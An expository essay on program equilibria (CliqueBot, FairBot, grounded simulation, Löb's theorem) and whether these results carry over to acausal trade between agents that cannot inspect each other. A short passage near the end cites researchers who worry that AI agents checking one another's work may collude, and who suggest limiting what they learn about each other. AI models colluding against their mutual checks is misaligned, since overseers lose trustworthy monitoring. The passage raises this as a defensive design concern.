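# From source-code cooperation models to acausal trade: which results survive when agents cannot inspect each other

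## What the models assume and what isolated agents lack

Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents that cannot signal, observe or affect one another. Each acts for the other's benefit because it has reason to believe the other is doing the same. Discussions of the idea usually start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason to defect. Computer scientists and game theorists have studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code, and have proved that such programs can cooperate stably in a single round. Some writers take these proofs as a sign that acausal trade can work. But the programs have a great deal of information that isolated agents would lack, and it is unclear how much of the result survives without it.

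### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

Suppose two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Defecting changes neither payoff. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
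|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. But both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2 instead of 0. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who works on game theory at Carnegie Mellon University, described the same game to Filan as a choice between raising one's own utility by 1 and raising the other player's by 3. His version adds 1 to every number in the table, which doesn't change the incentives.

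In a program game, each player submits a computer program rather than choosing an action directly. Each program receives the text of the other as input and outputs an action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built the idea on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A pair of programs forms a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program against the other's.

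Tennenholtz's program for the dilemma, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each gets 2. A player who submits anything else, even a program that always cooperates, meets defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Several people seem to have had this idea independently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace program games back to a 1984 paper by McAfee, with Howard and Rubinstein also preceding Tennenholtz.

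Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. In any finite game, program equilibria can produce every combination of payoffs that the players could reach by some choice of strategies, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. That range includes mutual defection, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium with each other. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it.

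CliqueBot's obvious weakness is that two people have to write the same file. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, pointed out that CliqueBot will defect against a copy of itself if someone adds a comment to the copy, or if one version is written in Python and the other in C++. Oesterheld told Filan that a stray space would also cause defection, and that the natural remedy is for the players to talk beforehand and agree on a text. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld had already judged the exact-copy equilibrium unlikely to occur in practice. Later designs still take the opponent's code as input, but they respond to its behaviour instead of its exact text. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. Grounded simulation usually runs the opponent's program and copies the result, but with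 a small probability it cooperates without running the program.

### A trade without contact

*"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) defines acausal trade as a deal that two agents reach although they cannot interact causally. A fuller definition would add that each agent serves the other's goals because it predicts that the other does the same, or because it takes its own choice as evidence that the other does.

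*Acausal trade barriers* gives an example. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley values only staples, and nothing that happens to one can affect the other. Each can make one item of the kind it values or ten of the kind the other values. If both make what the other wants, there are ten paperclips and ten staples instead of one of each. If we replace ten with three, the payoffs are those of the standard game plus 1: Clippy gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates.

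The same source then assumes that both agents know all these facts, use the same kind of decision theory, and are identical apart from their locations and goals. Each will conclude that they will either both cooperate or both defect, and will choose the better outcome. These assumptions are a reasonable starting point, but the result depends almost entirely on them. Clippy is assumed to know that Stapley exists, what Stapley wants and can do, and that Stapley thinks exactly as Clippy does.

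Other writers have imagined more distant and less familiar partners. Leslie (1991) imagined a double of himself in another half of the universe, with no causal link between the halves. He could get a bird killed there simply by throwing a stone in the right way here. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers a universe large enough to contain vast numbers of civilisations that cannot reach one another. Some of their members make decisions in a similar way to humans but have different values. They could all gain by pursuing a mixture of everyone's goals, but they can neither communicate nor enforce an agreement, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma with very many players.

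### What a program game supplies

Players in a program game have, by definition, several things that agents in Clippy's position, or in Treutlein's large universe, would have to replace or do without.

The most conspicuous thing isolated agents lack is the opponent's exact code. In Tennenholtz's set-up, one computer holds both programs, and each can open the other as a file. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls full transparency a strong assumption even for AI systems already in use, because outsiders can often query a model without seeing its internal workings. Humans also have some access to one another. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) mentions tone of voice and facial expression and, at greater cost, contracts and audits. An isolated agent has none of this access. It can base its belief about what sort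 of program its counterpart is likely to be only on general knowledge, including what it knows about itself.

The models also assume that the programs share a formal system. CliqueBot requires only an agreed programming language, which Tennenholtz restricts so that every program halts. Programs that search for proofs, such as FairBot, also require a shared proof system. Critch fixes one for both players at the outset, such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with some additions for convenience. Isolated agents have had no chance to agree on axioms, and one of them might not reason by formal proof at all.

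Both players also know the payoffs. The programs often don't use them. CliqueBot and FairBot, for example, never refer to the payoff table, but their programmers know that the action labelled "cooperate" is the one worth exchanging. Clippy is in a harder position, since it can do Stapley a favour only if it knows that Stapley wants staples and not, say, fewer paperclips. Treutlein's model allows for this ignorance by giving each agent a type, which covers its values and circumstances, and assuming that agents have only probabilities for each other's types.

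Those probabilities also take the place of the single, identified opponent that a program game assumes. CliqueBot takes a particular player's source code as input and responds to that player. An isolated agent may have no direct evidence that any counterpart exists. If it believes in counterparts, it probably believes in many possible ones, and its action is a response to all of them at once. A type to which it assigns zero probability adds nothing to its expected gains, however cooperative that type is.

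In a program game, the submitted code also determines the action, so a player cannot show the other side a cooperative program and then do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* questions why, without such a rule, players who can see each other's intentions should expect those intentions to be carried out when ignoring them would be more beneficial. Program games remove this problem by assumption. Even if an isolated agent worked out its counterpart's policy, it would still need a reason to think the counterpart would follow it.

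Some results need shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues study programs that simulate one another, with and without a random sequence that all of them can read. With the shared sequence, their programs can reach any attainable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimum the others could force on it, for any number of players. With only private randomness, simulation-based programs of the kind they consider cannot in general reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. But in the standard dilemma, each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two actions (minus 1 from its own cooperation, plus 3 from the other's), and for games with that structure Cooper and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that needs only private randomness. The lack of shared random numbers is therefore the least troublesome gap for isolated agents, at least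 in games this simple.

### Dependence

These gaps are of very different kinds, and it helps to have one number on which to compare their effects. Let p be the probability that the counterpart cooperates if the player cooperates, and q the probability that the counterpart cooperates if the player defects. The dependence, d, is the difference between them:

d = p − q

A player who cooperates gets 2 with probability p and −1 otherwise. A player who defects gets 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The expected payoffs are

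cooperate: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

defect: 3q

and cooperating comes out ahead by 3p − 1 − 3q, which is 3d − 1. With the standard payoffs, then, cooperating is better than defecting exactly when 3d is greater than 1, or d is greater than 1/3. The threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player, so in the original version of Clippy's problem, with ten items instead of three, it would be 1/10.

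Whether a player should cooperate depends only on the difference between p and q, which measures how far the counterpart's action varies with the player's own. Confidence that the counterpart is generous is therefore no reason to cooperate in this game. If a player puts p at 0.95 and q at 0.90, cooperating is worth 1.85 and defecting 2.70, because the counterpart will probably cooperate anyway. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, the counterpart is much less likely to cooperate overall, but cooperating is worth 0.5 and defecting 0.3.

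Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave an equivalent condition. Two separated prisoners can each take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other declines the thousand. Lewis averages the probability that the prisoners match if one takes the thousand and the probability that they match if one declines it. He finds that declining has the higher expected value when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the thousand to the million. In the notation above, the average is (1 + d)/2, so his condition reduces to d > r. The average match rate must therefore exceed 50.05 per cent with his sums of money, compared with two thirds under the standard payoffs.

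The match rate and the dependence are easy to confuse. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes two players whose decisions are "80% correlated", meaning that when one cooperates, the other does too with probability 0.8. If the same holds for defection, q is 0.2 and d is 0.6. This is still well above the threshold, and cooperating is worth 1.4 while defecting is worth 0.6.

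A perfect conditional cooperator, which cooperates if the player does and defects if the player does not, is at the top of the scale. Here p is 1, q is 0 and d is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 more than defecting. CliqueBot reaches a d of 1 only against a player choosing between an exact copy of CliqueBot and a program that defects. If the player is choosing between "always cooperate" and "always defect", CliqueBot defects either way, so d is 0.

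At the other extreme, the counterpart's program receives no information about the player's. If nothing else connects the two choices, p equals q, d is 0, and cooperating loses 1. Duclaux and colleagues show that when the programs in a program game learn nothing about each other, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game, which leaves mutual defection in the dilemma. Isolated agents also receive no information about each other. Whether d must therefore be 0 for them depends on whether anything other than information can connect two choices in a way that matters, and decision theorists disagree about that.

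### Which dependence counts

Two psychological twins are in separate rooms, and each knows that the other thinks just as they do. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause. Neither twin's choice influences the other's, so the probability that the other cooperates is the same whichever way a twin chooses, and the causal value of d is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious". Lewis calculates how little correlation is needed for the expected values to favour declining the money, which is the cooperative choice, but says he would take it however alike the prisoners were.

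Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities. A twin's choice is excellent evidence of the other's choice, so p is close to 1, q is close to 0, and the theory recommends cooperating. This recommendation does not depend on why the two choices are correlated.

It does make a difference to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as an alternative to both in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They argue that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output with the best results, counting the results everywhere something computes that function. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe work out the same sum. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads the answer on one can be fairly sure of the answer on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence,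 and it also holds, more weakly, between an agent and someone with an imperfect model of how the agent decides. The twins compute the same function, so d is again 1 and they cooperate.

The evidential and functional answers differ when a correlation does not run through the agents' reasoning. The usual illustration is an imaginary lesion that makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, although smoking itself is harmless. In its standard form, evidential decision theory advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Functional decision theory permits it, since the lesion does not compute anybody's decision. The same distinction would apply to two isolated agents who tend to cooperate together only because a shared trait inclines them both to cooperate without acting through their deliberation. Their d could be well above 1/3 for an evidential agent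 but would be 0 for a functional one.

An agent's estimate of d must also account for the decision theory its counterpart follows. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that causal decision theorists will not cooperate with anyone they cannot affect, so cooperating with them would be foolish, whereas two evidential decision makers could cooperate if each thought they were likely to reach the same decision. However, Treutlein lists some variants of causal decision theory that recommend cooperating with an identical program.

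This disagreement does not affect Tennenholtz's theorem. A programmer who submits CliqueBot against CliqueBot causes the other program to cooperate, because the other program reads the submission and acts on what it finds, so the dependence is 1 on all three theories. The program itself is in a different position. Critch observes that it outputs its cooperative action after the step that benefits it, the opponent's reading of its code, and he concludes that causal decision theory is a poor guide to how such programs behave. Even so, the opponent does read the program's code. Isolated agents receive nothing from each other, so any case for cooperation between them has to rest on an evidential or subjunctive dependence that a causal decision theorist will not count.

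There are broadly three views of what the program-game results imply for isolated agents. The first is that they show acausal cooperation is possible, because the cooperation comes from reasoning about the other program, and an agent could in principle reason about a program it had inferred instead of read. The essay *acausal normalcy* takes this view, proposing that distant agents could write out arguments about each other much as FairBot searches for proofs. The second is that the results concern connected agents and establish little about isolated ones, because each program cooperates in response to code it has received. The third is that similarity can replace inspection, because an agent that reasons like its counterpart can learn something about the counterpart's decision from its own. This idea is known as superrationality, and Treutlein's model extends it to agents scattered across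 a large universe.

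## The view that the models show acausal cooperation is possible

The programs in this section cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because of what each can work out about the other. Most explanations of cooperation in this game add something to it, such as a contract, an expectation of meeting again, or players who are copies of each other. These programs need no such addition. Their programmers may never have communicated and may have written quite different code, each program acts once, and nobody punishes a defector afterwards. On this view, an isolated agent could cooperate for the same reason without reading the other agent's source code.

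### FairBot against FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, an agent that cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that it will, and defects against one that always defects, because there is no such proof to find.

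When FairBot plays another FairBot, both cooperate, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The outcome is much less obvious here, because each program searches for a proof about the other, whose action depends on its own search for a proof about the first. Neither is instructed to go first, so it is natural to expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of FairBot with a limit on proof length would do. Around 95 per cent wrongly predicted defection.

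The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. We write □P for the statement "P has a proof in Peano arithmetic". By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove □P → P only where it can prove P anyway, even though we would hope that anything with a proof is true. If it proved □P → P for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Levine points out that when P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

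Now call the two programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Barasz and colleagues keep the programs separate in this way so that the proof doesn't depend on their being identical. The argument then runs:

1. □B → A. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does.
2. □A → B. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does.
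3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof that both cooperate can get from it a proof that each does.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). Given a proof that both cooperate, line 3 supplies a proof about each program, and by lines 1 and 2 both programs then cooperate.
5. A and B. Line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of P, and this is its conclusion.

Löb's theorem requires Peano arithmetic itself to prove line 4. It can do so because lines 1 and 2 follow from the programs' code and line 3 is elementary logic. By the theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves that both programs cooperate, so each program's search finds the proof it needs and both players get 2.

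The premise □P → P, which would ordinarily express trust in the proof system, holds in line 4 because of how the two programs work. Each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate.

The argument avoids an infinite regress because it is finite and never traces one program thinking about the other thinking about the first. Critch and colleagues explain the reasoning behind Löb's theorem in words, roughly as follows. Let P be "both programs cooperate", and construct a sentence S that amounts to "if S has a proof, then P". (Logicians know how to build self-referential sentences like this in arithmetic.) Suppose S has a proof. The system can verify that it does, and can combine this fact with S to prove P. By line 4, a proof of P makes P true. So if S has a proof, P is true. This is what S states, so the reasoning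 so far is a proof of S. Since S has a proof, P is true.

The logic does not inherently favour cooperation. Critch and colleagues also describe CupodBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, by the same proof as for FairBot with the actions swapped, even though CupodBot sounds more generous. Oesterheld explained to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels in these programs, and that two copies end up taking whichever action they try to prove. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the length-limited FairBot meets CupodBot. CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects, so CupodBot gets −1 and FairBot gets 3. To cooperate, two agents must therefore be disposed to look for proofs of cooperation, as well as able to reason about each other, and an isolated agent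 would have to expect that disposition in its counterpart.

### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot never gets the payoff of −1. This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem or any assumption about the opponent, so a player can safely submit FairBot against an unknown opponent.

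Mutual cooperation is therefore also an equilibrium. A program that defects against FairBot gets 0, because no proof of its cooperation exists. A program that cooperates gets 2 if FairBot can prove that it does and −1 if not, so no program earns more than 2. For a player choosing between "always cooperate" and "always defect", p is 1 and q is 0, so the dependence d is 1, compared with 0 for the same choice against CliqueBot. Critch and colleagues stress that FairBot's opponent has to cooperate legibly. If its code is too complicated to analyse, it gets no reward for cooperating, and d falls back to 0.

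FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway, earning 2 when it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against a defector only because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't rule out such a proof without that assumption. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. In effect, it checks that the opponent's cooperation is conditional before cooperating itself. To show why this matters, Barasz and colleagues imagine someone with a cold, whose virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. The patient has no reason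 to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined isn't strictly a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Critch replaced it with DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which can run because it checks only proofs of up to k characters. It defects if none of them proves that the other agent cooperates. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate if both their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. The result also covers any agent that cooperates whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation within a limit that grows with the length of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues have since re-derived DupocBot's cooperation with itself and checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked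 mathematics. How large k has to be is still unknown, and Levine lists it as an open problem.

An unguided search through every possible text takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and Critch and colleagues observe that if both programs try the known proof first, they will finish in a fraction of a second. They also give a randomised version of the program, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When two such programs meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 0.9 if q is 0.95. The result therefore allows some unpredictability in the agents, although each program still needs a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q.

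### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also run its opponent's program and copy what it does, which is simpler than searching for proofs. But two such programs would run each other forever. Oesterheld's grounded simulation avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability, e.

Suppose both players submit this program with the same e. Player 1's program cooperates outright with probability e, and otherwise runs player 2's. Player 2's program also cooperates outright with probability e, and otherwise runs player 1's again. The chain continues beyond n runs with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The expected number of runs, counting the first, is 1/e. With e = 0.05, that is 20 runs, and fewer than 1 in 100 chains go beyond 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the result of the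 one it ran. Player 1's program therefore always cooperates, and so does player 2's, through a chain of its own.

Making e smaller lengthens the chain. Filan found this wasteful compared with the proof-based approach, because the many rounds of back and forth between the programs produce no new information. Oesterheld broadly agreed but suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

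For the equilibrium, consider a player who faces grounded simulation and is free to submit anything. If the player's program always cooperates, the opponent cooperates either outright or by copying, so p is 1. If it always defects, the opponent cooperates only when it does so outright, so q is e. Therefore

d = 1 − e

and cooperating is better as long as 1 − e is greater than 1/3, which means that e must be below 2/3. With e = 0.05, d is 0.95, and cooperating is worth 2 while defecting is worth 0.15. Randomising doesn't help. A program that cooperates with probability x has an expected payoff of 3e + (2 − 3e)x, which is highest at x = 1 whenever e is below 2/3. Nor can a program cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit for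 a game whose payoffs are the standard ones plus 1. He includes e = 2/3 itself, where the player is indifferent.

Unlike FairBot, grounded simulation loses a little to a program that always defects, on average e, or 0.05 in this example. But it can deal with opponents that are hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, whereas a program can simply run the network.

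Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation to a later one. But the actual game has only one round, and the others are simulated. This supports the view that agents can cooperate without a shared history if they can work out how such a history would go.

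The different designs also cooperate with one another. Oesterheld shows that any pairing of grounded simulation, DupocBot and PrudentBot cooperates, provided PrudentBot tolerates the small probability e. When DupocBot meets grounded simulation, a proof that the simulating program cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, and the simulating program would then copy it. The simulating program therefore cooperates if its cooperation can be proved, and Löb's theorem then implies that both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues found that two FairBots can, within limits, cooperate even if they use different formal systems. These results matter a good deal to the case for acausal trade because isolated agents cannot settle on a design together.

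### Arguments between distant agents

Of the examples in the models, Critch's example of two DupocBots comes closest to isolation. The two programs run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, and neither computer's output affects the other's. No program can get 3 instead of 2 by printing "defect" against DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate. Apart from the code that each computer already holds, the two programs are in much the same position as Clippy and Stapley.

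Distant agents would presumably not search for formal proofs. Filan suggested that the proofs in these models stand in for good beliefs about the other player, and hoped that something like Löb's theorem would hold for looser kinds of reasoning. Oesterheld agreed that the proofs stand in for such beliefs, but added that the mathematics was some distance from how it would really work. Barasz and colleagues think their results support some of the intuitions behind superrationality, but they answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. They describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial, and think the theorems show that a better approach to decision theory is possible, without showing that it is practical.

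In a later essay, Critch extended the idea to civilisations that can never make contact. In the usual account of acausal trade, civilisation A simulates civilisation B, which is simulating A, and so on until they reach an agreement. For example, A might make some paperclips that B would find beautiful, in exchange for B giving some animals happy lives. Critch argues that it would be more efficient for each civilisation to write an argument about the other, because nested simulations keep getting deeper unless something stops them, while an argument like the one for FairBot is self-validating and takes only a few lines.

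The advantage is greater with more than two parties, because an argument about a group doesn't branch the way simulations do. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a grounded program simulates two opponents instead of one, each run starts 2(1 − e) new runs on average. With e = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. Their own programs solve this by controlling the random numbers that each simulation receives.

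One of the tools Critch recommends is Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a simpler proof. It says that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". The premise then states that everyone will cooperate if there is a proof that a proof of cooperation would be enough to bring it about. The conclusion takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). This is true of any statement x.
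2. □(x → (□x → x)). Line 1 has a proof.
3. □x → □(□x → x). By line 2, anyone with a proof of x can turn it into a proof of □x → x.
4. □x → x. This combines line 3 with the premise.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 has a proof.
6. x. This combines line 5 with the premise.

The derivation needs no self-referential sentence. In Critch's essay, x can also be a norm. Agents consider whether to support the norm, knowing that others are doing the same, and support it if they find the reasoning sound.

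Critch thinks that an agent should work out what the population of distant civilisations tends to value and produce that, rather than look for one-to-one trades, because many civilisations would then reward it at once. For example, using the standard payoffs, suppose that one cooperative act still lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but benefits ten counterparts, each of which can give 3 in return, and that d is only 0.05 for each. The effect on any one counterpart is worth 0.15 to the agent, far less than the 1 it gives up, but the effect on all ten is worth 1.5.

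Critch suggests that a whole population could favor a norm of respecting boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting their planet. Paperclips are unlikely to be that popular, but he expects boundaries to matter to almost any living thing or society. He sees human moral philosophy as a rough, unfinished attempt to discover norms of this kind.

This part of the argument is much more speculative than the theorems. One reply to the essay described a hypothetical case in which most civilisations detest logarithmic spirals for reasons nobody on Earth could know, which would create a norm against spirals that humans had never suspected. It also questioned whether the FairBot proofs were the right model, because proof search is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the argument far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trying a known proof first would avoid some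 of the intractability, but only for agents who already know which proof will apply to their counterpart.

### The premise about the other agent

Löb's theorem removes the infinite regress from the FairBot argument, but the argument still starts with a claim about each program. FairBot 1 can get line 1 from its own code. Line 2, □A → B, describes how the other program behaves, and FairBot 1 gets it by reading that program, since logic alone can't establish it. If the second program always defects, Peano arithmetic cannot prove line 2, and the argument never reaches line 4.

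The other methods require the same knowledge at different points. A grounded program needs its opponent's code in order to run it, and even an imperfect simulation must be based on something known about the opponent. Payor's lemma assumes the knowledge in its premise, which states what every member of the group will do if a certain proof exists. A civilisation that writes a self-validating argument about a distant one must already have reason to think that the distant one acts on such arguments.

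Critch and colleagues make this requirement explicit when they apply DupocBot to human institutions. They imagine two institutions that will each cooperate once they know the other is going to. The two sign a "cooperative affidavit" predicting that both will cooperate, and the prediction comes true without enforcement because both act on it. But the affidavit comes with records of inspections in which representatives of each institution examined the other's policies, culture and personnel. Critch and colleagues say that most of the work of achieving cooperation is in adopting suitable policies and producing these records.

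A distant civilisation could adopt a policy like DupocBot's on its own, but it could not inspect other civilisations or let them inspect it. It would instead need a general belief about other civilisations, perhaps that those which survive tend to act on arguments for mutual cooperation. That belief would be an empirical guess, and its counterpart would have to make an equally favourable one.

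## The view that the models describe connected agents and say little about isolated ones

In a program game, each program receives its opponent's code, so it does not have to guess whether the opponent acts on arguments for cooperation. On a more sceptical view of acausal trade, this access to code explains the whole result. If so, the theorems describe agents who communicate in an unusual format, and they are no better evidence about isolated agents than a theorem about contracts.

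### What happens when a player changes programs

Oesterheld told Filan that choosing programs instead of actions would make little difference if the programs had no access to each other's code. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out that when two people each write a program, ordinary game theory can analyse the choice those people face without any account of how the programs themselves should reason.

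Suppose that Alice and Bob both submit FairBot in a game with the standard payoffs. Critch and colleagues define the outcome of such a game with a line of code that runs each program on the other's source. Bob's program therefore receives Alice's file, finds a proof that her program will cooperate, and cooperates. Alice gets 2. If she submits DefectBot instead, a program that ignores its input and always defects, Bob's program receives a different file. There is no proof of cooperation to find, so it defects, and Alice gets 0. Her change of program alters what Bob's program does through a series of physical steps:

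Alice's choice of program → the file that Bob's program receives → the result of its search → its action → Alice's payoff

As with CliqueBot, then, even a causal decision theorist has reason to submit FairBot.

Now suppose nobody delivers Alice's file. The first arrow disappears and the others remain. Bob's program still runs a search and acts on the result, but its input is the same whatever Alice submits. If the input is an empty file, the search fails and the program defects. If the input is always a copy of FairBot, the search succeeds and the program cooperates, so p and q are both 1 and d is 0. Alice then gets 2 by submitting FairBot and 3 by submitting DefectBot. If she submits FairBot, Bob's program has correct information about hers and reasons from it validly. But it would have had the same information if she had submitted DefectBot, so she has no reason not to submit DefectBot.

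The need to share code is a problem for the argument that cooperation comes from reasoning and not from contact. Löb's theorem explains how Bob's program can complete a successful proof search once it has Alice's file, but it must first receive that file. The two programs that run in separate rooms and print their answers simultaneously look isolated only because the example begins after someone has copied each program's code onto the other's computer.

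Conitzer and Oesterheld also acknowledge that program equilibrium "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason" and instead requires the designers to be rational. Clippy is in the program's position, already running and facing a decision, and no designer can send its code to Stapley. Arguing for cooperation between isolated agents also requires settling the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, which the analysis of Alice and Bob avoids.

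### What the models are for

These models were mostly developed with connected agents in mind. Critch and colleagues give the examples of a company reading another company's bylaws and a software system reading another's source code. They describe Tennenholtz as mainly interested in software systems that do business over the internet. Kalai and colleagues used a similar model, published in 2010, to represent commitments between human institutions, such as legal contracts. Cooper and colleagues add interactions between language models, where the "programs" are human-written prompts.

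Conitzer and Oesterheld consider two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and doesn't care about the other's streets. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans streets while the other gives to global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. Cooperating, which here means giving to global warming, therefore lowers a fund's own total by 10,000 units and raises the other's by 20,000, so it is worthwhile only if d is above 1/2.

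In their example, an AI system manages each fund, and its code is public because donors demand transparency or the funds hope outsiders will find bugs. The two systems can then read each other's code and cooperate. Oesterheld gave Filan a similar example and added that a charity could say nothing about how its system worked, in which case these dynamics obviously would not arise.

Critch and colleagues connect their models with communication even more closely. They argue that players can reach a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game only if each has somehow learned what the other will do, perhaps through discussion or a mediator. The players could use the same channel to reveal their programs and reach a better outcome. Critch and colleagues expect similar results for institutions that see each other imperfectly and have only probable knowledge of each other. But such institutions can still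 partly observe each other, which agents in different universes cannot do.

Duclaux and colleagues, by contrast, want to prevent some kinds of cooperation. They worry that AI agents assigned to check one another's work will collude, and suggest that designers could reduce the risk by limiting what the agents can learn about each other. This strategy assumes that collusion depends on this information.

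None of this limits what the theorems prove, and Barasz and colleagues had superrationality in mind when they wrote about FairBot. The applications are relevant because in all of them it is reasonable to assume that the players can learn something about each other, an assumption that is disputed for isolated agents.

### Trade that is blind in one direction or in both

Some examples of trade without contact are persuasive because one party can see what the other has done. Suppose Clippy lives long before Stapley, in the same place. Clippy makes staples and leaves them where Stapley will look. It never learns whether Stapley makes paperclips in return, but Stapley can see whether there are staples. If Stapley makes paperclips with probability 0.8 when it finds staples and 0.1 when it finds none, d is 0.7. Cooperating is worth 1.4 to Clippy and defecting is worth 0.3. A causal decision theorist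 would agree that Clippy should cooperate, since the staples help cause the paperclips.

Stapley's decision is harder to justify in this way, because only Clippy's half of the trade is causal. Clippy has already acted, so nothing Stapley does now can get Stapley more staples. Stapley has a self-interested reason to reciprocate only if Clippy's decision depended on a prediction of whether Stapley would.

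If Stapley is in another universe, Stapley will never find the staples or notice their absence. Clippy may still believe, with good reason, that Stapley expects staples to exist somewhere and will, with probability 0.8, make paperclips in return. But if Stapley would have the same expectation whatever Clippy did, p and q are both 0.8. Cooperating is still worth 1.4, but defecting is now worth 2.4. Clippy has a reason to cooperate only if Stapley's expectation varies with Clippy's actual choice, even though no news of that choice can reach Stapley. Agents in this position may not even be sure that the other exists, as in the separate-rooms model in Armstrong's *Acausal trade* (2017).

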